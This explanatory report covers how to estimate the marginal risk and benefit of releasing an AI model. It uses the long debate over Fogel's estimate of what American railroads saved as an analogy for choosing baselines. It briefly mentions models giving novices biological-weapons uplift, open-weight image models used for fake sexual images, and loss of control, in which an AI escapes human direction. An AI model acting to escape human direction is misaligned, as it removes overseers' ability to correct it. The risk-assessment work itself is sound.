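# Estimating the Risk and Benefit an AI Model Adds Over Its Alternatives

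## What marginal risk and marginal benefit mean

The marginal risk of an AI model is the additional harm people could do once it is released, compared with what they could already do using search engines, textbooks, expert colleagues and older models. Its marginal benefit is the additional good they could do. A company deciding whether to release a new model needs to know both. Each is the difference between a world with the model and a world without it. Only one of those worlds will exist, so someone has to estimate what would happen in the other.

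The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A patient novice with access to a library already has some chance of success, however tiny, and the worry was how much the models would increase that chance.

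### The basic terms

The counterfactual is the specified world without the technology, which an analyst compares with the actual world. For a model that is good at laboratory biology, it might be the coming year if the company does not release the model. The baseline is the set of tools, people and other models that the analyst assumes would be available to use instead in that counterfactual. If a student would otherwise have used a search engine and asked a postdoc, those two are the baseline. Analysts have used baselines as different as human performance and the technology of 2023. They can reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on which baseline they choose.

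Risk here means expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, all added up. Absolute risk is the total expected harm from a system, or from all systems together, with no baseline subtracted. If misuse involving a model would kill twelve people in an average year, its absolute risk is twelve deaths a year. Marginal risk is the expected harm with the system minus the expected harm under a stated baseline. If the people misusing the model would have killed ten people in an average year with older tools, the marginal risk is two deaths a year.

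*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the Australian research group Data61, defines marginal risk as R(new) − R(baseline). "Marginal" does not mean small here, as it does in everyday speech, and the difference can be negative. R covers several quantities, including security, privacy and cost, so a new system can be worse than the baseline on one and better on another.

Marginal benefit is the same subtraction with value in place of harm. If a clinic gets translations worth $50,000 a year from a model, and would have got $45,000 worth from older software, the marginal benefit is $5,000 a year. A company that subtracts the baseline from harms but counts the full $50,000 as a benefit biases the comparison towards release.

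Uplift is the change in what people can do when they have access to an AI system, compared with a control group. If 30 of 100 novices finish a laboratory task with the model and 20 of 100 finish it without, the uplift is ten percentage points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses of the word. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute applied it to what bad actors might manage to do. OpenAI has used it for improvements between one model version and the next, with no human in the comparison. Some writers use it only for improvements, but in this report it can also be zero or negative. In every case uplift measures ability, which a person can gain without using it to harm anyone.

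An open-weight model has parameters, the numbers that training produces, that anyone can download and then run or change on their own hardware. One example is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI co-wrote, that vetted security partners tested the model before the full weights came out. Open-weight models affect both sides of the subtraction. Once another developer's weights are public, they stay in the baseline permanently because nobody can recall them. A company that releases its own weights has to count what people could do after removing the safeguards, which Tse and colleagues treat as the case to test for.

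### Why people estimate differences

Absolute risk would be the more useful number if anyone could measure it, and some industries set limits on it. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts these figures with practice in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Frontier AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger safeguards but are not based on a stated probability or severity of harm.

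*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, and that there is little data to ground an estimate. The yearly probability of an AI catastrophe changes as the models change. But even if it were constant, three years without a catastrophe would rule out, at the 95 per cent confidence level, only probabilities above about 63 per cent a year. A hundred years without one would rule out only those above about 3 per cent.

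Comparison avoids part of this problem. The expected harm from some kind of attack is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. If a model raises the chance of success from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent and leaves the other two factors unchanged, expected harm rises by half, whether there are three attempts a year or three thousand. We can therefore find the proportional increase, or find that there is none, without knowing the total. If the model changes none of the three factors, it adds no expected harm, however large the total is.

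The analyst still needs to estimate the number of attempts and the damage to turn a relative increase in risk, such as 50%, into a number of deaths. The cancellation also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, which is doubtful for a tool that makes attempts easier.

The same reasoning applies to more ordinary risks. Chen and colleagues consider an organisation in which two people score each funding application, and a third is called in if the scores differ by more than, say, a full point. The organisation wants to replace one of the two with a language model. It has never had correct scores to check either arrangement against, and staff may resist an exercise that questions their past scores. Sometimes the right answer cannot be known even in principle, such as what a defendant held in jail before trial would have done if released. Chen and colleagues therefore compare the old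 and new arrangements on things they can observe, such as whether a system gives the same application the same score twice. This is practical, but a reviewer can be consistently wrong, and how much the comparison reveals about risk depends on how closely the thing observed tracks the harm.

For some harms, marginal risk is also no easier to estimate than absolute risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has modellers first estimate each step of a scenario without language models, using historical frequencies and past cases, and then estimate what the models add. This works for cyberattacks because people were breaking into computers long before chatbots existed. Loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction, has no earlier version to start from. The baseline in a world without AI is zero, so the marginal risk equals the absolute risk and is just as hard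 to measure.

### What a difference cannot show

A marginal risk of two deaths a year is the same whether the total is three or three thousand, so it cannot show whether the total is acceptable. Comparisons still tend to treat whatever exists now as acceptable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people usually accept an existing system because it has not failed badly yet or because nobody has a better one, and that they have rarely measured its risks. A new system that is no worse than the existing one may therefore still be unsafe.

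Small differences also add up. If ten releases in a row each raise expected harm by 10 per cent over the one before, expected harm ends up at about 2.6 times its starting level, even though no one approved an increase of more than 10 per cent at any step. Tse and colleagues warn of this for successive open-weight releases. Ziosi and colleagues call it a "boiling frog" dynamic and blame baselines that move with the industry.

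Some critics want to drop the idea of marginal risk altogether. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues that marginal risk, as an institutional concept, justifies unacceptable risk-taking. The reply is that a company controls only its own release, so if the total risk is already intolerable, withholding a model that adds none will not lower it. That reply seems right about the single decision, but it does not make the total tolerable. Somebody, most plausibly a government, still has to judge the total against a limit that does not depend on what the last company did.

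### Relative standards elsewhere: the transport rule

The relative test was in use before AI developers adopted it. European transport regulation has a well-known version called GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". *Classification of Risk Acceptability and Risk Tolerability Factors* (Tchiehe and Gauthier, 2017) explains that GAMAB originated in the French rail industry and holds that any new system should be at least as safe as the existing one. A close variant, GAME (*au moins équivalent*, "at least equivalent"), is French law. A 2017 decree requires anyone who builds or modifies a tram, metro or similar line to give passengers, staff and bystanders an overall level of safety at least equivalent to the existing level or to that of comparable systems.

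*Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from STRMTG, the French state technical service for guided transport and ski lifts, sets out the conditions that French authorities have added to that sentence. When a builder argues by comparison, the reference system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that exposed a safety defect, so matching an unsafe system is not enough to get permission to open. The builder must also account for engineering rules that have changed since the reference system was designed, so the standard rises as good practice improves. A builder cannot offset a higher risk of derailment or fire with a lower risk of hitting pedestrians. Where no reference system exists, as with an innovation, the builder may have to analyse the risks from scratch. Many frontier models seem closer to that case than to another tram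 line.

One of the rules directly conflicts with marginal reasoning. A new tram line draws people out of their cars, and if trams are safer than cars, some of those people will live who would otherwise have died. The tram really does save those lives, but STRMTG forbids builders to count them. Almost any tram compares well with a road, so counting them would inevitably make future systems less safe. The French rule therefore compares a new system with a vetted level of safety and deliberately ignores part of the counterfactual. Ziosi and colleagues present GAMAB as similar to marginal risk in AI, and it is, but AI developers have no agreed reference system.

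Other safety fields compare risks with a fixed reference point. British regulators use ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which no benefit justifies a risk above a set ceiling, and a risk below it can be tolerable if reducing it further would cost far more than the reduction is worth. Under a rule called minimum endogenous mortality, engineers compare the deaths a technical system may cause with the natural death rate of 15-year-olds in rich countries, which Tchiehe and Gauthier put at no more than one in ten thousand a year. This standard is also relative, but its reference point doesn't change when an industry gets more dangerous.

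### An older form of the question

Economic historians measure how much a technology adds by its social savings, the extra amount society would have to pay to do what it does now if it lacked the technology. Robert Fogel introduced the concept in the early 1960s to value the American railroads, which he compared with canals and wagons. *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010) gives the formula as the old cost per unit minus the new cost per unit, multiplied by the quantity people use after the innovation. If people buy a million units at $8 each that would have cost $10 each by the old method, the social saving is $2 million. In an estimate for an AI model, the search engine or older model takes the place of the old method.

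No published work appears to apply social savings to AI risk by name. The closest work in Leunig's survey is a 2002 paper by Bayoumi and Haacker on the economic gains from information technology. On Leunig's reading, it actually measures consumer surplus, the value users get from a good above what they pay for it. The link between the two literatures is therefore an analogy that needs testing. It could fail because freight had prices and left records, and Fogel was looking back at railroads that had been running for decades, whereas a company deciding on a release must predict harms that have no market price. It could also fail because the formula holds the quantity fixed at its later level, while a model that makes an attack cheaper may change how many people try one.

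## How economic historians valued the railroads

Historians have argued for more than sixty years over Robert Fogel's estimate of what the railroads added to the American economy. Many of the choices they disagree about also face anyone who estimates what an AI model adds. In symbols, the formula for social savings is

Social savings = (P₀ − P₁) × Q₁

where P₀ and P₁ are the old and new prices of a unit and Q₁ is the number of units people use afterwards. Strictly, P₀ and P₁ should be marginal costs, the cost to society of supplying one more unit. As Leunig notes, historians rarely find records of costs, so they use prices and in effect assume that markets are competitive. They usually express the result as a share of national income.

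Fogel assumed that, without railroads, the same freight would have travelled between the same places. The basic method is older than his work. In his reply to his critics, *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (1979), he pointed out that nineteenth-century legislators made such calculations when deciding whether to subsidise transport projects, and that the Prussian statistician Ernst Engel published one for the German railways in 1880.

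### Why wide use does not prove high value

Before Fogel, most historians thought the importance of the railroads was obvious. Boats carried six times as much American freight as railroads in 1851–52, but by 1889 railroads carried five times as much as boats. W. W. Rostow, who had a theory of how economies "take off" into sustained growth, called the railroads' influence in the United States "decisive".

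Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, argued that the switch from water to rail proved only that rail was cheaper, not how much cheaper. In his example, a Chicago shipper sells wheat at ninety cents a bushel and keeps nine cents as profit. If the railroad saves him two cents a bushel, his profit rises by 22 per cent, so he and all his competitors have a strong reason to switch from boats to rail. But two cents on every bushel of wheat that moved between regions in 1890 comes to $3.3 million, less than 0.03 per cent of a gross national product (GNP) of about $12 billion.

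According to Chicago Booth Review's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?* (2013), Fogel asked of any innovation, "What is it substituting for?" A chatbot with a hundred million users may add very little if its users would otherwise have used a rival nearly as good.

Albert Fishlow, who was valuing the pre-Civil War railroads at about the same time, found a real case of heavy use and low value. The trunk lines, or main routes, carried much of the traffic but accounted for only 8 per cent of the total social saving. They mostly ran where shippers already had good canals. The valuable lines replaced wagons, which were far more expensive than boats or trains.

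### The 1890 estimate, with wagons and with water

Fogel's first estimate covered the long-distance trade in wheat, corn, beef and pork. He looked at what the big Midwestern markets, such as Chicago and St Louis, shipped to Eastern and Southern cities in 1890, which he called interregional trade. He then asked what the same shipments would have cost under two baselines.

The first was the horse-drawn wagon. Moving a ton one mile cost about 25 cents by wagon and less than a cent by rail. About 12.7 million tons of corn and wheat travelled an average of perhaps 900 miles, so replacing the railroads with wagons would have cost about $2.86 billion. Fogel thought that adding livestock and road upkeep would bring the total to about $4 billion, more than a third of GNP. A loss of that size would have set the economy back two decades.

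The second baseline was water transport, and on freight rates alone the railroads' benefit over it was negative. Shipping grain by water cost 0.139 cents per ton-mile, against an average of 0.434 cents for the mix of rail and water that shippers actually used. Water routes were longer, averaging 1,574 miles against 926 by rail, but the freight bill would still have been $38 million lower without the railroads. Shippers preferred trains because water transport had other costs that its rates left out, and Fogel priced these one at a time.

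| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Freight bill by water, minus the actual freight bill | −38 |
| Cargo lost in transit | 6 |
| Moving cargo from one vessel to another | 16 |
| Holding larger stocks | 48 |
| Wagon haulage to cities away from the water | 20 |
| Canal and river works that taxpayers funded | 18 |
| Social saving | 70 |

The largest addition covers the slowness of boats and the closure of waterways for about five months of the year, which historians had thought decisive. Fogel argued that a city could make up for both by storing more grain. He allowed an extra month's stock for the slowness and five months' for the closure, about $297 million worth of goods in total. Interest on that sum at 6 per cent was $18 million a year, and storage cost another $30 million.

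The total of $70 million is 0.6 per cent of GNP, which Fogel rounded up to "about 1 per cent". Even if the railroads had carried everything free, the saving would have been only 1.3 per cent. The calculation is rough because Fogel used average distances from thirty randomly chosen pairs of cities. He had planned to compute the cheapest route for every shipment with and without railroads, but the economic historian Lance Davis points out in an essay on Fogel's later book that Fogel never did this.

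We can fairly compare the two results because both cover the same long-distance trade in the same year, although Fogel calculated the wagon figure for grain and scaled it up for livestock. Switching the baseline from water transport to wagons makes the social saving nearly sixty times as large.

Nobody would actually have suffered the loss in the wagon figure, though. At 25 cents a mile, hauling a ton of corn 900 miles would have cost $225, so nobody would have sent corn that was worth about $13 a ton in Chicago. The formula still counts the full $225 because it holds the quantity shipped at its 1890 level whatever the price.

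### Farms, canals and the 4.7 per cent ceiling

The same problem came up in a more realistic form when Fogel turned to the trip from the farm to the nearest big market. Many farms were far from a river, so without railroads they would have relied on wagons for much of the journey. His 1964 book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, gives two estimates, which he called alpha and beta, for this shorter-distance trade.

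Fogel calculated the alpha saving by keeping every shipment as it was and pricing it without railroads, which is social savings in its pure form. Leunig attributes 85 per cent of the alpha saving to replacing wagons. Davis reports that Fogel worked out alpha for a sample of counties in the North Atlantic region and got 2.8 per cent of GNP after including indirect costs.

To estimate beta, Fogel assumed that farmers would abandon land more than 40 miles from navigable water, since a railroad can't be worth more to a field each year than the crops the field grows. For that land he counted the lost rent instead of the absurdly high cost of hauling crops by wagon. *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck 2013), which has the same title as Fogel's book, divides the figure into $154 million a year in lost rent and $94 million in extra transport costs on the remaining land,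 which together make 2.1 per cent of GNP. Adding 0.6 per cent for long-distance trade gives 2.7 per cent, which economists now usually quote as Fogel's result.

Both estimates assume only the waterways that existed in 1890, after railroads had been taking business from canals for decades. Without railroads, Americans would presumably have dug more canals. Fogel checked routes and gradients on topographical maps, as a canal engineer would, and concluded that 37 more canals, totaling about 5,000 miles, would have been worth building. With those canals and some better roads, alpha falls to 1.2 per cent of GNP and beta to 1.0 per cent.

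To estimate an upper limit for the whole economy, Fogel extended the alpha method to non-agricultural freight, "rather crudely" in Leunig's view, and left out passengers. This gave 4.7 per cent of GNP. Davis summarises the book as showing that without railroads Americans would have reached their 1 January 1890 income by 31 March of that year. But Fogel had earlier equated a three-month delay with a loss of only 1 per cent. At the same rate, a loss of 4.7 per cent would mean a delay of more than a year, which is still far too short to support the claim that growth depended on the railroads.

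Fishlow's figure for 1890 was about twice Fogel's, a difference of roughly $0.6 billion a year, even though both scholars accepted the same formula. William Summerhill made two estimates for Brazil in 1913, one of them half the other, because he thought more than one figure for the cost of non-rail freight was defensible. Historians are this uncertain about the cost of the alternative even with archives full of freight rates, so a single number for an AI model should have a wide range around it.

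Estimates for other countries mostly fit the idea that the alternative matters. The social saving from railways was about 4 per cent of national income for British freight in 1865, and roughly 20 to 40 per cent in Mexico and Brazil just before the First World War, where there were few canals. But the figures for Russia (4.6 per cent in 1907), Colombia (4.8 per cent in 1924) and China (0.5 per cent in 1933) are lower than one would expect. Leunig suggests that these countries may have had good rivers, flat ground, too few railways or too little trade to carry on them. A low social saving can mean either that the alternative was good or that people made little use of the new technology, and we can't tell which from the total alone.

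The estimated social saving also depends on the year chosen. Nick von Tunzelmann put the social saving from all of Britain's steam engines in 1800 at about 0.2 per cent of national income. Watt's engines then supplied only 12,000 horsepower in total. The same calculation for 1850 would presumably have given a much larger figure.

### Holding the quantity fixed

J. Hayden Boyd and Gary Walton made the general objection in a 1972 paper on railroad passengers. Fogel's formula, which multiplies the fall in price by the final quantity, is correct only if people would have bought just as much at the old price. This means that the elasticity of demand, which for small changes is the percentage change in quantity when the price rises by 1 per cent, must be zero. That may be nearly true of plaster casts in a country with good health insurance, but it is not true of travel.

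The standard measure of what buyers gain is the rise in consumer surplus. Suppose a new technology cuts a price from $10 to $1 and people now buy 1,000 units. The social saving is the $9 price cut times 1,000 units, or $9,000. Someone who would have paid at most $2 for a unit gains only $1, but the social saving includes $9 for that unit. If the price elasticity of demand is −1 throughout, people bought only 100 units at the old price, and consumer surplus rises by about $2,303, or 26 per cent of the social saving.

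Leunig gives the general ratio for demand with a constant elasticity e. If r is the old price divided by the new one, then

Rise in consumer surplus ÷ social savings = (r^(e+1) − 1) ÷ ((e + 1)(r − 1))

At an elasticity of −1, the formula gives 0/0, and the ratio is instead ln(r)/(r − 1). The middle column below has Leunig's figures for that case, and the other two columns follow from his formula.

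| Fall in price | Elasticity −0.5 | Elasticity −1 | Elasticity −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a half | 83% | 69% | 50% |
| To a fifth | 62% | 40% | 20% |
| To a tenth | 48% | 26% | 10% |

Social savings therefore overstate the gain most when the price falls a long way and demand is elastic. They overstate it less when people already bought a lot at the old price, since those buyers save the whole difference. The formula works tolerably well for a minor improvement to something everyone uses, but badly for a drastic one that lets millions of people do what only a few could afford before. James Foreman-Peck estimated that by 1865 railways had cut the price of passenger travel in England and Wales to an eighth of the stagecoach price or less, with an elasticity of −1.3. With an eightfold fall and that elasticity, the social saving is 4.5 times the true gain to travellers. With his alternative estimates,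 a twelvefold fall and an elasticity of −1.5, it is 7.7 times the true gain.

The correction was smaller for the American railroads. Boyd and Walton found that changing the assumed elasticity from zero to −1 cut the social saving on passengers by 45 per cent. In 1979 Fogel agreed that they were right and that historians should start estimating elasticities. He calculated that the same change would cut his own agricultural figure by 28 per cent and Fishlow's freight figure by 48 per cent.

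Fogel could agree that his estimate was too high without weakening his argument. He had already written in 1962 that it was larger than the true saving, because people would have adapted to life without railroads by, for example, growing more food in the East. He wanted to show that the railroads were not indispensable, and an estimate that is small despite being too high supports that claim. It would not have helped someone trying to prove that the railroads were important.

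A company can use the formula in the same way to put a rough ceiling on what its customers gain from a model. For harm, the same method gives an underestimate. Suppose a model leads some people to attempt attacks they would never have tried without it. An analyst who assumes the same number of attempts would have happened without the model includes those attempts in the baseline, so the baseline risk comes out too high and the marginal risk too low.

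### Prices, costs and a busier canal system

Peter McClelland objected in 1968 that Fogel had compared prices when he should have compared costs. If canal owners had been overcharging and the railroads forced rates down, shippers gained what canal owners lost, and society as a whole was no richer. Canal rates above cost make Fogel's saving too large, and railroad rates above cost make it too small. (Stanley Lebergott had gone further and argued that where rail and water both survived, the saving must have been zero.)

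Fogel answered in 1979 that any monopoly profit on the canals was mainly a transfer between Americans, and he doubted that boat operators had much power to overcharge. He quoted New York State's comptroller, who reported 4,749 boats on the state's canals at the start of 1883, with almost as many owners, and blamed the operators' troubles on their failure to act together. Critics had also disputed the freight rates Fogel used. He calculated that correcting them would have raised the agricultural saving from 1.78 to 1.81 per cent of GNP.

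McClelland's second objection was that Fogel took the water rates of 1890, when boats carried a small share of the traffic, and applied them to a world in which boats carried nearly all of it. If the canals had become congested, rates would have risen. Fogel had considered this in 1962 and thought the only likely bottleneck was the Erie Canal, which carried 3.2 million tons a year and could take 10 million. Without railroads, its traffic might have reached about 13 million tons, more than it could take but well within the capacity of the larger canal that New York later built to replace it.

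In 1979 he calculated that if the hypothetical canals had cost twice what he supposed, the agricultural saving would have risen from 1.8 to 1.9 per cent of GNP. Some critics said that many of the rivers he relied on were too shallow, and he calculated that digging 5,000 miles of canal alongside them would add another tenth of a percentage point. He also repeated Fishlow's point that, in McClelland's own data, canal traffic doubled between 1859 and 1863 and freight rates ended up almost where they had started.

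Rates rose in between, but Fishlow dismissed this as irrelevant to a long-run question. That seems fair for the railroads, since Fogel imagined an economy with decades to adjust. It would be a worse answer for an AI model whose developer is deciding whether to release it next month, because the people who would otherwise have used it will have only the alternatives that exist then.

Fogel's replies are persuasive about the size of the numbers. Most of the disputed items change the result by a tenth of a percentage point or less, so it would take very many of them to make the transport saving large.

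### Gains outside transport

Paul David made a different objection in 1969, that Fogel had counted only what people saved on transport. Cheaper transport also lets other businesses sell to more customers, and if their unit costs fall as they grow, the economy gains more than the transport savings. David suggested that the full benefit could be ten times the social saving.

He gave no examples of industries where this had happened and did not estimate the effect for any, so the figure of ten is little more than a guess. But the mechanism is real, and Leunig gives the example of Sears, whose 1897 mail-order catalogue ran to 786 pages and perhaps 40,000 products. Such a business needs to deliver quickly and reliably across the country, and canals that closed for much of the year would have been a poor substitute for railroads. Nicholas Crafts and Abay Mulatu later measured a related gain, from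 firms being able to cluster together, for Britain in 1911. They found it was small because the canals already worked well, which is also why Fogel's number was small.

For a long time nobody had a good way to measure such effects for the United States. Comparing counties that got a railroad with counties that didn't can show which did better, but not whether the country gained, because a new line also affects the places it doesn't reach. It may draw trade away from a neighbouring town, or make an existing line more useful by connecting it to somewhere new.

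### Market access

Donaldson and Hornbeck dealt with this by measuring each county's market access, which is roughly the number of people its producers can reach, with distant and expensive customers counting for less. For county c it is approximately

MA(c) = sum over all other counties d of τ(c,d)^(−θ) × L(d)

where L(d) is the population of county d, τ(c,d) is the cost of trade between the two counties, and θ governs how sharply trade falls as that cost rises. A new line a thousand miles away can raise a county's market access if it opens a cheaper route to a city. Donaldson and Hornbeck built a map of the railroads, waterways and wagon routes and calculated the cheapest route between every pair of counties.

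Donaldson and Hornbeck found that between 1870 and 1890 the value of a county's farmland rose by about 1.1 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in its market access. Railroad companies may have built where land values were about to rise anyway, so they repeated the analysis using only changes in access to distant markets, and the result largely held up. They then estimated that removing every railroad in 1890 would have cut the value of farmland by 63.5 per cent, a yearly loss equal to 3.4 per cent of GNP.

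That estimate is only moderately above Fogel's 2.7 per cent. The two methods are very different, so their close agreement is good evidence that the direct loss to agriculture was about this size. A much larger estimate was not possible, because all the farmland in the country yielded only 5.35 per cent of GNP a year.

Fogel had thought that his 5,000 miles of hypothetical canals would offset 30 per cent of the loss on the farm-to-market trade. Donaldson and Hornbeck found that the canals would offset only 13 per cent of the fall in land values. Canals could bring most farms within 40 miles of cheap transport, but in 1890 the average farmer hauled goods only about 10 miles to a railroad. Better country roads would have offset about 20 per cent of the fall.

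They also estimated that the loss would be 22 per cent larger if boat operators had charged more without railroads to compete with. Some of that increase would be a transfer to the boat owners, as Fogel had argued about monopoly pricing. But the effect is a problem for any baseline that uses today's prices, since an alternative may be cheap partly because it has to compete with the technology the baseline leaves out.

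Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, used the same approach for manufacturing and got far larger estimates. In the census data, a county's manufacturers spent on average about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for each dollar of revenue. They take this as a sign that factories were too small, for example because of monopoly pricing or a shortage of credit. If a railroad leads such a factory to use $80 more of inputs, the factory produces $100 more of goods, and society gains $20 that appears in neither the freight bill nor the price of land.

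Their model estimates how far national productivity would have fallen in 1890, as a share of national income, if the railroads had vanished. Productivity here means the value of output minus the cost of inputs. The estimate depends heavily on how many people would have lived in the United States without the railroads.

| US population without railroads | Fall in productivity | Fall in workers' living standards |
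|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.5% | 32.7% |
| 33% lower | 14% | 22% |
| 51% lower | 20% | 13% |
| 66% lower | 26.7% | None |

In the bottom row, people leave or never immigrate until those who remain are as well off as people actually were in 1890. In the top row, everybody stays, crowds into the places that boats can reach, and becomes much poorer. Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the outcome would have fallen between the two. These losses are in addition to the direct saving on transport, so even with the population unchanged the total is 5.5 plus Fogel's 2.7 per cent, or 8.2 per cent, about three times his figure.

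Nearly all of the difference from Fogel comes from his assumption that resources outside transport produced value equal to their cost, so an economy that used fewer of them would lose nothing extra. Under the same assumption, Hornbeck and Rotemberg's additional loss is zero. They have evidence for a gap between value and cost in manufacturing, but they assume it extends to farming. Without that extension, the 26.7 per cent figure falls to 16.5 per cent.

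Under their assumption, Fogel's estimate is also no longer an upper bound. He reasoned that letting people ship less could only reduce the loss, because they would give up the shipments that mattered least to them. But if a factory's output is worth more than it costs to make, society loses whenever the factory produces less, and the loss is greater the more production responds to the price of transport. *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments* (Hornbeck 2025) reports 2.7 per cent for social savings, 3.2 per cent for the final version of the land-value estimate and 27 per cent with the distortions included. It concludes that social savings are "not a meaningful upper bound".

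He is right about the bound, at least for an economy with gaps as large as the ones he measured. The 27 per cent is less certain than the 2.7, because it depends on a model of where two-thirds of the population would have gone. The two figures also measure different things. Fogel's is what it would have cost to move the same goods another way, while the 27 per cent is how much output, net of its costs, the country would have lost if much of its population had never come. Anyone estimating what an AI model adds has to choose between the same two measures. It is easy to calculate what a clinic saves on translation, but hard to put a value on treating patients it couldn't treat before.

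## Choosing the baseline

Fogel's estimate of how much railroads saved was nearly sixty times larger when he compared them with wagons than when he compared them with boats. The choice of baseline can matter just as much for an AI model. Suppose 12 of every 100 novices can finish a difficult laboratory task with a new model, and its developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that raises the success rate by five percentage points or more. The success rates below are hypothetical.

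| What the novices would use instead | Successes per 100 | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No digital help | 2 | +10 |
| A search engine | 5 | +7 |
| Personal help from a human expert | 20 | −8 |
| AI models of 2023 | 6 | +6 |
| The developer's previous model | 9 | +3 |
| The best open-weight model | 10 | +2 |
| A competitor's closed model | 12 | 0 |

The model needs safeguards under three of these baselines and not under the other four. A developer who could pick the baseline after seeing the results could justify either decision.

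To narrow the choice, it helps to ask whether the people concerned can get the alternative, whether they would know about it and switch to it, and whether it would be better or worse if the new model did not exist. Williams and colleagues raise the second question about people with bad intentions, who may not know which model would help them most or may find it awkward to change. Fogel tried to answer the third with his hypothetical canals. The answers also depend on who the people are, since a state weapons programme has alternatives that a lone teenager doesn't.

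### Where the AI version came from

Much of the current use of "marginal risk" in AI goes back to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. People were then arguing about whether developers should publish model weights at all, and they often talked past each other. One side would show that an open-weight model could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, and the other would reply that the internet could too. Kapoor and colleagues adapted a method from computer security, called threat modelling, so that everyone would have to cover the same ground. For each kind of misuse, an analyst should:

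1. identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources;
2. establish how much of this risk exists without open-weight models;
3. describe the defences that exist already;
4. give evidence of the risk that open-weight models add;
5. consider how easily defenders could deal with the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Steps 2 and 3 make up the baseline, so it includes defences as well as tools. A model that writes perfect phishing emails adds little risk if spam filters would catch the emails no matter who wrote them.

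Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found six incomplete. The studies of phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons had no evidence for step 4, the marginal risk itself. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that none of the six studies was enough by itself to show that open-weight models had made society less safe, not that the studies were wrong.

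They also worked through two cases of their own. They judged the marginal risk to be low for tools that find security holes in software automatically. They knew of no real attack that had used an open-weight model this way, attackers had already used such tools for years, and defenders had them too. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had used a Telegram bot to make more than 100,000 of these images, and Photoshop had long made them possible, but only for people who were good at it. An open-weight image model takes very little skill to use once someone has adapted it to depict a particular person.

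The early 2024 conclusion about security holes depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. Any estimate of marginal risk can go out of date if its assumptions stop holding, which is a good reason to write them down.

The framework does not settle which baseline to use. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting called the Columbia Convening, quotes an earlier brief by some of the same researchers, who wanted people to consider risk "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies". Comparing an open-weight model with the same model kept on a company's servers helps a developer decide how to release it, while comparing it with a search engine helps decide whether to release it at all. Kapoor and colleagues allow for both comparisons, and they warn against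 assuming that a closed release is safe, because its safeguards can fail too. They also say their framework is not enough for a release decision, since it has no way to weigh risks against benefits.

### Doing without AI

One baseline is a person with no digital help, who has only books, equipment and what they already know. A government might use this baseline, with data from cases before the internet, to estimate how much computing as a whole has changed a threat. It is a poor guide to whether to release a model, because almost everyone who could use the model can also use a search engine, and the comparison credits the model with everything the internet already provides. The baseline makes more sense for some benefits. For example, a health worker in a village with no internet may have no digital alternative to an open-weight model on a laptop.

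Search engines are free and everybody knows about them, so they easily pass the first two tests. They are the natural baseline for deciding whether a type of model is dangerous enough to need safeguards at all. Researchers can collect the data by giving a control group internet access but no chatbot. However, search engines keep changing, and they now put AI-written answers above many of their results. A control group that reads those answers is using a language model. Researchers can block the answers to get a cleaner experiment, but the baseline then reflects a way of searching that fewer and fewer people use.

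Analysts use human experts as a baseline in two ways. They can ask how well a novice would do with an expert's help, as in the table above, or they can give experts the same test as the model and compare the scores. Either can help them judge whether a model could replace a scarce specialist, which matters for both clinics and terrorist groups that can't recruit one. Good data are expensive to collect, and *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 115 human baselines in AI evaluations, concluded that current methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to reliably measure differences between human and model performance.

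The bigger problem with experts is availability. A virologist may explain a method to a student but will probably refuse to help with a weapon, and may report the request to the police. The figure of −8 in the table is right only for novices who already have a willing expert. It might suit a state programme with its own scientists, which would have nearly the same access to experts without the AI model. For anyone else, the figure makes the model look much safer than it is.

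### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Michael Chen and Jide Alaga, 2025) divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the already available models that would most enable harm, which may be the most capable or the least protected.

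Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which type of baseline they used. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025), a survey of the Forum's member companies' policies, gives examples. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model's risk, while Microsoft included the open-weight models available at the time. Two companies that both report "low marginal risk" may therefore be comparing their models against different baselines.

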